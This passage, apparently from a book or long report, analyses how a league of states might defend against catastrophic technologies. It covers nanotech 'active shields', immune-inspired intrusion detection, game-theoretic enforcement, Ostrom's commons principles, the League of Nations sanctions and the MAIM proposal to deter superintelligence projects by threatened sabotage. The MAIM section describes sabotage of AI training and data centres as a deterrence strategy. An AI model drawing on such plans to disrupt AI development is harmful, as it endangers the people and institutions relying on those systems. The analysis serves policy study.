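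He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, while leaving computer simulations legal. Later he and Michael Vassar outlined a worldwide defence along these lines, called NanoShield, for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

The monitoring is not very threatening. Infrared satellites already watch forests and the climate, and a league could share the images with every member, as the Open Skies Treaty did with aerial photographs. The case for a worldwide fleet of defensive machines is far weaker. Somebody might deliberately build a free-roaming replicator, but Drexler himself became less worried about accidents, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that factories would not need such replicators.

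A more realistic case comes from biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, because immune systems might fail to recognize them. Heat sensors would not detect such bacteria, but sampling might.

### Components that distrust one another

A shield with one owner gives that owner great power, whatever limits its designers set. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, writing for the Foresight Institute, therefore propose a multipolar active shield. Many parties would run parts of it, and each part would watch the others as well as the outside world. If one part used force illegitimately, the rest would combine to shut it down. The designers would assume that any part might become corrupt, so none would have to trust another.

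Anyone could examine the shield's rules. Members would simulate and test them together, then deploy the shield at the same time. The three authors point out that the United States offered other nuclear powers its devices for preventing unauthorized launches, because everyone is safer if nobody's missiles are launched by mistake. They compare the shield to Ethereum, a blockchain on which thousands of computers check the same transactions and reject any that break the rules. The comparison is limited because rejecting a false transaction does almost no harm, while a shield that wrongly destroys a laboratory cannot restore it or bring back the people inside.

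Joint action against a rogue part works only if the honest parts outweigh it, notice it in time and agree to act. These conditions depend on one another, especially if the rogue part can copy itself. The table shows how long the honest parts have before a rogue part that doubles every hour is as strong as they are, assuming they stay the same size.

| Rogue part's share of the force at the start | Time if all the others act | Time if only half of them act |
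|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 25% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 40% | 35 minutes | None |

A member with 40 per cent of the force could overpower the others if it kept half of them out of the fight, perhaps by bribing or frightening them. If forces could not multiply, the others would have longer to decide what to do, but they would still need to be stronger than that member. A shield in which members contributed in proportion to NATO's present defence spending would fail at once, since the United States accounts for more than half of that spending. Members would need to limit the largest share to well below half, and keep to that limit even when one of them could cheaply supply more.

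Agreement is hard because the rogue part can lie. If A reports that B has attacked and B reports the opposite, C has to decide whom to believe. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that when parts can alter the messages they pass on, the honest parts are sure to agree only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. A system therefore needs at least four parts to cope reliably with one liar. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit, as long as nobody steals the keys.

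Members can follow the same open rules without running the same program. A different team should write each member's software, so that a single flaw cannot compromise every component at once.

Automation also removes the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse criminal orders. Soldiers sometimes do this, and the world has expected it of them since the Nuremberg trials, but a machine has no conscience. Duettmann and her co-authors suggest that every armed machine should carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera, and that owners should publish the footage after a delay. They would accept a delay of 20 years at first and then try to shorten it. The footage might eventually expose a crime, but members would need to see one another's recordings immediately to stop a rogue component.

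### Whether the shield could arrive in time

Finney's most serious objection is that the shield needs more advanced technology than the weapon. To protect every plant, animal and fungus from hidden replicators, Freitas imagined about a thousand billion billion microscopic robots that would enter each living cell about once a year and examine it for 100 seconds. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attackers' machines in Freitas's scenario were less efficient than grass.

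Drexler argued that engineers could design and simulate defences before anyone could build the weapons, and that automated research might give them the equivalent of a million-year lead. But attackers could also use automated research, and a good simulation of a shield includes designs for the weapons it has to defeat. Defenders would therefore need more resources and an earlier start to gain a lead, and a group of states could lose both advantages by arguing over who should pay.

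Finney's objection matters less for simple parts of a shield. Satellites, air sampling and vaccine stockpiles do not require anyone to master the technology they guard against. A league could have these ready first and rely on human teams to respond, which might be enough against a threat that doubled once a day.

Marlow (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal" in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller about nanotechnology. He thought they would give weapons of mass destruction to non-human intelligences, which would have to be infallible. He proposed instead a swarm of simple machines throughout the air, the oceans and the ground, with no central command. Each machine would constantly signal that all was well. If the signals in one place faded, nearby machines would attack whatever was there, including any part of the swarm that had gone wrong.

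Marlow was too hard on Drexler, who allowed for semi-automated shields, and the swarm is itself an active shield by Drexler's definition. The swarm also has a problem with false alarms. If a shield had a million sites and each gave one false alarm every thousand years, there would still be about three a day. A solar storm that silenced thousands of transmitters would look like a massive attack. The first response to an alarm should therefore be reversible, such as sealing a building.

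Marlow conceded that the swarm could not exist before the technology it guarded against, so the earliest years would be the most dangerous. He suggested putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a hydrogen bomb that would go off if anything escaped. He also admitted that if the swarm went rogue on a large scale, nothing could stop it. Freitas preferred defenders that cannot copy themselves, which avoids the worst of this danger because a faulty machine cannot multiply.

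### Arms races between forces that multiply

Even an active shield that worked perfectly against small groups might fail if its owners came into conflict. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the late 1990s, does not discuss active shields by name, but it describes the kind of conflict that could break out. If two rivals can both make weapons with self-copying factories, a side that starts one generation late is at a disadvantage of about two to one. At Gubrud's speculative speed of 15 minutes per generation, an hour's delay would make that sixteen to one. Neither side could safely wait to see whether the other had really begun to arm.

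The danger continues after both sides have armed. Their forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and an attacker could order every machine to strike its nearest opponent simultaneously. The victim's machines could strike back automatically, but word of the attack would take time to reach them. Surprise gives the attacker a greater advantage when opposing machines are closer together.

This is a problem for a multipolar shield, whose parts must stay close enough to watch one another. One solution is to place members' sensors among one another but keep their weapons apart. Members would then get some warning before weapons came within range, but the shield would respond more slowly to a replicator. A league that feared its own members more than small groups should accept that delay.

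Gubrud thought the same instability could arise without nanotechnology. If AI could run mines, factories and armies without people, the whole system could in effect copy itself, although more slowly than molecular machines. This version of his argument is more relevant to the near future. It is also less extreme, because a factory that took six months to build another would leave time for inspectors to notice and governments to negotiate.

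He doubted that deterrence could keep the peace between rivals with self-copying weapons, and concluded that the world would eventually need an integrated security system. Countries would keep their local laws but would no longer confront one another with separate armies. Until then, he thought states could at least promise not to mass-produce such weapons or prepare factories to make them, and let treaty partners monitor their territory for violations. He wanted them to do this while relations were good, because no country would welcome intrusive monitoring during an arms race.

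### The danger of a permanent takeover

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson say people should be aghast at the surveillance and force their own proposal would involve, and they fear that an active shield may itself be a "permanent military takeover". They have no simple answer to the danger that one country will deploy its shield first, or that others will attack to prevent it.

The Foresight Institute proposal still argues for trying to build a worldwide armed shield, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, and to arrive without internal checks unless someone designs them in. That is a reason to study such designs and to limit the armed drones and cameras that already exist. It is a much weaker reason to build the shield now, since the forecast could be wrong and building the shield would help make it come true.

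The largest owners could take over a shield by changing its rules, without any component breaking them. If five owners hold 30, 25, 15, 15 and 15 per cent of the force, and votes are weighted by those shares, the two largest and any one other could reach a two-thirds majority and add new targets against the wishes of the rest. Adding targets or powers should therefore need the consent of every member, while removing them should need only a few votes. Each member could also have the right to disconnect the weapons on its own territory, but not the sensors. A government might use that right to protect plotters, but the other members would still see what was happening through the sensors and could send people to deal with it.

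## Designing defences on the model of an immune system

The active shields that Drexler imagined need many parts that can act quickly without orders from a centre. The human immune system works this way. Its white blood cells find and destroy invaders that are new to the body, and no organ directs them. Computer scientists have tried to copy it since the 1990s, with mixed results.

### How the body manages without a commander

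Lymphocytes are white blood cells that circulate through the body. Each carries receptors of a randomly generated shape and reacts when something fits them. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, point out that lymphocytes detect an infection locally, so the immune system has no single point of failure.

Local detection also works well in a society, because the first person to notice something odd is often far from the central authorities. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control blamed an outbreak of brain inflammation in New York on St. Louis encephalitis. Tracey McNamara, a pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, doubted this because birds were dying too, and St. Louis encephalitis rarely kills birds. The cause was West Nile virus, which nobody had found in the Americas before.

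A lymphocyte that recognizes an invader makes many copies of itself. In one type, the copies have slightly altered receptors, and those that fit best multiply fastest. A society can likewise copy a good test or a piece of software within hours, but it can't train more inspectors that fast. It also needs a reliable measure of what works. The body selects cells by how well their receptors fit the invader, whereas an agency that wants a larger budget can claim successes that nobody can check.

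Some of the successful cells live for years and defeat a second infection before the patient notices any symptoms. Vaccines and shared lists of malicious software give a society this kind of memory, and members of a league can easily exchange them. Memory helps little against the first use of a new weapon, and it can do harm. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues note in *Challenges in cybersecurity* that antibodies from a Zika infection can make a later case of dengue more severe.

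Random receptors will sometimes fit the body's own cells. T cells therefore mature in the thymus, where most of those that bind to the body's own proteins die. This tolerance is the hardest feature to copy, because nobody can list all the harmless things people do, whereas the body has roughly 100,000 kinds of protein to leave alone. A defence that looks for unusual behaviour could flag a harmless chemist with a strange hobby, and a government could define normal behaviour as loyalty to itself.

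People's immune systems also differ from one another. Molecules called MHC carry fragments of a cell's contents to its surface, where lymphocytes can detect them. Each person has only a few of the hundreds of MHC variants, so a virus that escapes detection in one person may not escape it in the next. Schrom and colleagues think that bodies use diversity much more widely than computer systems do, because markets reward standard products. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Computers running other systems kept working. A league whose members use different detection methods gets similar protection, but loses some of the savings from buying one system together.

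### Random detectors that ignore normal activity

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the work of the thymus into a method for noticing changes to computer files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The method, called negative selection, has four steps:

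1. Record the normal data and cut them into strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Discard every candidate that matches a normal string. Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions.
4. Deploy the remaining detectors and raise an alarm whenever one of them matches something.

Suppose the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The candidate 1100 agrees with 0000 in the last two positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 never agrees with a normal string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the detector matches the new string in the two middle positions and raises an alarm.

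If a detector matches a random string with probability p, the chance that n detectors all miss an intrusion is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.01, about 230 detectors bring the miss rate down to 10 per cent. The designer has to generate more candidates than that, because each must avoid matching any of the s normal strings:

candidates needed = n ÷ (1 − p)^s

About 630 candidates are enough with 100 normal strings, but more than five million are needed with 1,000. Making the detectors more selective (p = 0.001) reduces this to about 6,300 candidates, which would supply the 2,300 detectors then needed for the same miss rate.

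Each site generates its own detectors, so sites should have different blind spots. If ten sites each miss 10 per cent of intrusions independently, an intrusion that reaches all ten will escape them all only once in ten billion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that it exploits a blind spot they all share, it will escape about once in a hundred. Forrest and colleagues described one such blind spot, which is that detectors miss a virus built entirely from pieces of the normal program. They suggested cutting the program into strings of a different length at each site, which would leave the virus fewer pieces that pass as normal everywhere.

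Even without a shared blind spot, one in ten billion is only the chance that all ten sites miss the intrusion. An attacker who needs to get into just one site has a 10 per cent chance of going undetected there. If that site is a laboratory holding a pathogen that could kill billions, the other nine sites' detectors don't help.

### Results on real networks

In the 1994 experiments, ten detectors always detected when a simple virus called Timid had infected a program file, and two did so about 73 per cent of the time. Forrest's group later adapted the method to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. In simulations based on the network's recorded traffic, the system detected all seven real intrusions and gave about two false alarms a day. But the researchers had excluded traffic to web and file servers, which constantly get connections from new visitors and so have no stable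 pattern of normal use.

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley had much worse results when they described normal traffic in more detail, using 33 features for each connection. Their 1,000 detectors caught less than 16 per cent of the test records from any attack and wrongly flagged 12.6 per cent of normal ones. They calculated that catching 80 per cent would take about 644 million detectors, which their computer would need 1,429 years to generate.

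A large computing cluster could probably now do that work within weeks, but the method had another problem. When Kim and Bentley went from 100 detectors to 1,000, the share of normal connections the system flagged also rose, from 7.9 to 12.6 per cent. They concluded that negative selection should only be used to remove bad detectors, as the thymus does, and that finding good ones needs another method.

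### False alarms and autoimmune disease

Suppose a worldwide system monitors a billion activities, ten of which are attacks. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless activities. It would raise about ten true alarms and a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 100,000 would be real. Detecting every attack would hardly change that ratio. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

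Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described the same problem in a network of a few dozen computers. He assumed two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, so he expected the person in charge to start ignoring the alarms.

The body reduces false alarms by requiring a second signal. A T cell that binds to something normally attacks only if other cells also signal danger, and otherwise it shuts down or dies. The table shows what happens to the billion activities if several independent tests, each as accurate as the first, must all agree.

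| Tests that must agree | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

Real tests would not be fully independent. A vaccine laboratory may grow the same virus, buy the same equipment and hire the same specialists as a weapons laboratory. If 1 per cent of the harmless activities that fail the first test also fail the others for reasons like these, about 10,000 false alarms remain. Also, the body's second signal often depends on tissue damage, but a league can't wait for damage if the first attack could be catastrophic.

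Using force automatically in response to such alarms would resemble an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the healthy cells that make insulin. A shield that raided a building after every alarm from a single test would carry out a million mistaken raids to stop ten attacks. If one raid in a thousand killed a bystander, about a thousand innocent people would die.

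A defence can also do great harm by overreacting to a real attack. Schrom and colleagues give the example of septic shock, in which chemical signals that help to kill bacteria at each infected site build up in the bloodstream and can kill the patient. Something similar happened on computer networks in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it searched for new computers to infect so aggressively that the traffic disrupted Air Canada's check-in system.

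Attackers might also trigger the defence on purpose, for example by planting evidence in a rival's laboratory. Schrom and colleagues warn that any message between defenders could be forged, and suggest basing decisions on the combined signals of many agents, so that one false signal has little effect. A league should therefore require both independent evidence and a human decision before anyone uses force.

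### When partial coverage protects everyone

Vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone. R0 is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects R0 × (1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out if that number is below one, which is true once v is greater than

1 − 1/R0

This is the herd-protection threshold. It is 80 per cent for a disease with an R0 of 5, roughly that of smallpox, and about 93 per cent for one with an R0 of 15, typical of measles.

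The formula is unreliable when unprotected people live close together. In 2025 measles spread from Gaines County in Texas, where about 82 per cent of kindergarten children had received the vaccine, compared with nearly 93 per cent nationally. Texas recorded 762 cases, and two children died. An attacker could deliberately look for a community with low vaccine coverage. In a place where nobody was immune and nobody intervened, a disease with an R0 of 5 would eventually infect about 99 per cent of people.

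An attacker can also infect many people at once. If R0 is 5 and 90 per cent of people are immune, each initial infection leads to an average of two cases, including the first. Someone who infected 10,000 people at airports would therefore cause about 20,000 cases, even though immunity was well above the herd immunity threshold. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that the vaccine did not cover.

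The threshold applies only to harm that spreads from one victim to the next. Intercepting 80 per cent of bomb plots still lets 20 per cent through, and more will succeed if plotters can move to the gaps in coverage.

### Automated cyber defence in 2025 and 2026

Recent automated defences for computers mostly repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. In August 2025 the Pentagon's DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven autonomous systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. Together they found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

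False alarms are easier to handle in a search for software flaws than in a search for plotters, because a system can prove a flaw is real by producing an input that makes the program fail. Without that proof, people have to check each report. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026. Poor reports, many written with AI, had overwhelmed them, and fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had been genuine.

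The skills that help defenders find flaws can also help attackers. In early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced working attacks 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. In April the company gave that model only to selected organizations, so they could repair their software first. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide whose defences would improve first.

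### Where the analogy breaks down

Natural selection favours immune systems that help their owners leave descendants, and they can do this without saving every life. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually recovered. Bostrom would count the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so a defence could work as well as immune systems have in the past and still fail by his standard. Diversity between countries might save some of them from an attack, but a league should not accept the loss of the others.

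Immune systems also face opponents that do not plan. A virus mutates at random, and each new variant has to survive in a living host. A human attacker can buy the same detection software as the defenders, test weapons against it in private and strike in many places at once. A virus that kills too quickly may die out before it spreads, but that does not restrain someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Defenders can plan too, for instance by developing a vaccine against a virus that has never infected anyone.

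The immune model therefore suits computer networks better than laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Companies can restore infected computers from backups and use what they learn from successful attacks to improve their defences. A league defending against a pathogen that could kill billions might never get the chance to learn from the first outbreak.

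## Punishing a member that breaks the rules

When a league catches a member government cheating, there is no higher court to punish that government, so the other members have to impose the penalty themselves. The threat of a penalty deters only governments that expect the others to carry it out. This can work when the same governments deal with one another year after year, because each has future cooperation to lose.

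### What a cheat has to lose

Suppose two countries have promised each other not to build a certain weapon, and in every round each decides whether to keep its promise. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each country does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

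Elinor Ostrom notes in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) that standard theory predicts no cooperation even in a repeated game if both sides know when it will end. In the last round, neither country has future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Since both expect this, they have nothing to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

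With no known last round, the threat to stop cooperating for good after any cheating can hold the agreement together. Let δ again be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Honesty pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. If the victim takes k rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 points k times, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. When cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, δ must be about 0.84.

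Suppose a round lasts a year, and a government has a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and doesn't care what happens after it does. Its δ is at most 0.8, so it might comply if others would notice cheating within three years, but it would cheat if they took four. Faster inspection can therefore make a short-sighted government more likely to comply.

Ending cooperation forever is harsher than necessary to deter cheating, and it would allow one false accusation to destroy the agreement. If δ is 0.9 and the victim notices after one round, suspending cooperation for two rounds is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the victim takes four rounds to notice, the suspension must last eight rounds.

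### When one betrayal ends the game

These threats work only if the victims can still punish the cheat afterwards. In a Type-2a race for decisive advantage, a country tries to get a weapon or an AI system that would put it beyond punishment. If it succeeds, it gets 5 points in every later round instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating, so no value of δ makes honesty the better choice. More patient countries have even more reason to cheat, because the total gain from winning is 2/(1 − δ), which is 4 points when δ is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.9.

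Such a country might still hold back if it expected to fail. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with 1 point a round, because the others stop cooperating. If p is its chance of success, the attempt pays when

5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3

or when p is above one half. If dominance were worth 21 points a round, the attempt would pay at any chance above one in ten. Members can therefore deter a bid for dominance by making it likelier to fail or by reducing what the winner would gain. Fear complicates this, since a country that believes its rival is about to win expects nothing in any later round. It then has reason to try first even if its own chances are poor.

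### Rules that farmers and fishers enforce on each other

People cooperate more than the simplest theory predicts. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. Their rules varied widely, but she identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements shared.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles against 91 later studies. They rated each study's support from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. Most of the opposition came from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. They also coded 77 cases, recording whether each feature was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles in two. The totals differ between features because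 many cases lacked information on some of them.

| Ostrom's principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
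| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4a. Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
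| 8. Small bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all but nesting. Monitors who answer to the users had the strongest association with success. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had paid guards. In one, households hired and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, the villagers had no say over their work, and overcutting was becoming a problem. A league should likewise have its inspectors answer to the members that depend on their findings.

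Penalties also have to be enforced. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well.

These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. A study of 95 forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after the forest had begun to decline.

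Cox and colleagues did not test large systems. They thought several of the principles, including fair sharing of costs and cheap settlement of disputes, could plausibly apply at higher levels of government, but they were uncertain. The evidence is most relevant to a league's routine offences, such as late payments or delays in admitting inspectors. These resemble taking too much water, because they do limited harm and the offender has to deal with the same neighbours next season. A warning followed by rising penalties makes sense for such offences, but not for a government that is secretly preparing a pathogen.

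Many of the communities also had the support of a state. Irrigators in New Mexico still share water under agreements reached in territorial courts more than a century ago. A worldwide league would have no such courts, so the communities' success does not show that the same rules would hold between great powers.

### Climate policy without a world authority

Reducing greenhouse gases is a much larger test and a clear example of a Type-2b problem, since each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts. Ostrom argued in 2009 that governments should not wait for a global agreement, because cutting emissions often brings local benefits too, such as lower heating bills from insulation and better air near cleaner power stations. When Berkeley, California, offered $1.5 million in loans for solar panels and other improvements, property owners applied for all of it within ten minutes.

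She wanted cities, states and regions to experiment and learn from one another, alongside global policies. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* goes further and claims at least six advantages for this approach over centralized national climate policy, including competition between decision-makers.

Ostrom acknowledged that free riders could leave emissions cuts to others, and that a factory facing strict rules could move to a country with lax ones, which economists call leakage. Companies could also exploit badly designed rewards. Under one international scheme, refrigerant makers received credits for destroying a powerful greenhouse gas called HFC-23, and some produced more of it to destroy it. Researchers at Stanford estimated that the credits had cost over €4.7 billion, when destroying the gas should have cost about €100 million.

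Emissions have kept rising since she wrote. The Global Carbon Project estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly a fifth, from about 32 billion tonnes in 2009 to 38 billion in 2024. Growth slowed from about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s to less than 1 per cent in the decade to 2024. Emissions fell in Europe and the United States but grew by about half in China.

Growth slowed partly because of the kind of experiment Ostrom recommended. German subsidies created a large market for solar panels, Chinese manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and the price of panels has fallen by about 90 per cent since 2009. Countries that had contributed nothing could then cut emissions at a profit. But nobody can say how much of the slowdown came from policies at many levels, or whether a strong global authority would have done better.

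Decentralized action has done much less to make countries accept emissions cuts that cost them money. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2026, the European Union began applying a carbon price to imports of steel, cement and several other goods. This reduces leakage and gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves. A league could use trade in the same way against Type-2b problems if the harm builds up slowly enough for the policy to take effect.

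### The League of Nations and Abyssinia

The members of the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had promised to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its rules. On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. The League imposed sanctions on 11 October, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. They banned loans to Italy and various imports and exports, but did not cover oil, coal or iron. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the sanctions ended on 15 July.

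Italy invaded Ethiopia openly, and the League's Council declared it the aggressor within four days, so detection was not the problem. The missing condition was a penalty that would outweigh what Italy expected to gain from the conquest and that the strongest members were willing to carry out. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) describes an oil embargo as potentially the most effective measure. Britain and France could also have closed the Suez Canal to Italian supply ships, as the education site tutor2u points out. They did neither, partly because they wanted Italy as a partner against Germany and feared a war in the Mediterranean.

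Britain had still pressed the League to act. Strang explains that voters strongly supported the League, and by-elections in 1934 and 1935 had convinced the cabinet that it would lose the next general election badly if it refused to impose sanctions. Ministers therefore had a reason to punish Italy visibly, but not necessarily hard enough to stop it. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia. The press published the plan and the two governments dropped it after a public outcry, but Mussolini had learned how little they wanted a confrontation.

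Tougher sanctions might still have failed. The working paper *1935 sanctions against Italy* concludes from industrial records that Italian industry would have survived an embargo on coal. An oil embargo would have depended partly on the United States, the world's largest producer, which was outside the League. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week, though he may have been exaggerating.

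Graduated penalties work well among irrigators, but they gave Italy time to conquer Ethiopia. A league should therefore agree in advance on severe penalties for the gravest offences and impose them as soon as such an offence occurs. It should also compensate members that lose trade by imposing the penalties, and try to persuade major suppliers outside the league to take part.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

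A recent proposal calls for states to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals. Those rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

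The sabotage would begin with covert interference with a model's training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Under the proposal, states would explain these steps to one another beforehand, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM is meant to make the project fail. In the game above, it lowers p, the chance that a bid for dominance will succeed.

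*Detection.* In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rival states could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leave few traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A state could lose everything by missing such an advance, or start a war by attacking over one that never happened. If each of two rivals had a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about a third.

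*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, and it would learn this only from the inspections that the threat is meant to bring about. Espionage could solve this problem, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only if it were already good enough to prevent most mistakes.

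*Red lines.* Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states should act when a rival uses a large fleet of AI systems to do AI research without human involvement. The MIRI essay objects that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, and that once research is fully automated there may be little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They add that a red line can work without being precise, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas governments might disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed a line.

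Sabotage could lead to escalation because it may only delay a project. The MIRI essay notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The essay's author took part in war games in which both sides sabotaged each other repeatedly but never stopped AI development. If delay is not enough to deter a rival, a state may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which brings it closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such heavy defences would be expensive and would reveal the owner's intentions. Those intentions might justify stronger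 measures against the project, but would not make the measures safer.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists the difficulty of identifying the attacker among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because sabotage can stop a project whoever carries it out. But a victim that guessed wrong might retaliate against an innocent country.

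*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the hardest objection to answer, which is that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having rivals destroy it. If a state loses no more by failing than by holding back, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since it could slow a determined rival and steer it towards less dangerous methods. Preventing the race is a more ambitious aim, and states would need to gain something by holding back, such as secure access to civilian AI that their rivals had promised to leave alone.

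Other researchers want to make winning less valuable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry and its surroundings more resilient, so that states would have less reason to attack one another over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war. In the game above, if dominance were worth 5 points a round instead of 21, an attempt would need a one in two chance of success to be justified, up from one in ten. Resilience also does less harm than sabotage if a government has misjudged its rival, though nobody yet knows how well any country could withstand an opponent with superintelligence.

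## Introducing the order without provoking an attack

A country that is about to complete a shield may soon be able to attack its rival safely. This gives the rival reason to attack first, while its weapons can still get through. This first-strike instability can arise even if the country building the shield means no harm, because the rival cannot be sure of that. A league therefore needs a safe way to introduce its defences as well as a good design for them.

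### Why a half-built shield is dangerous

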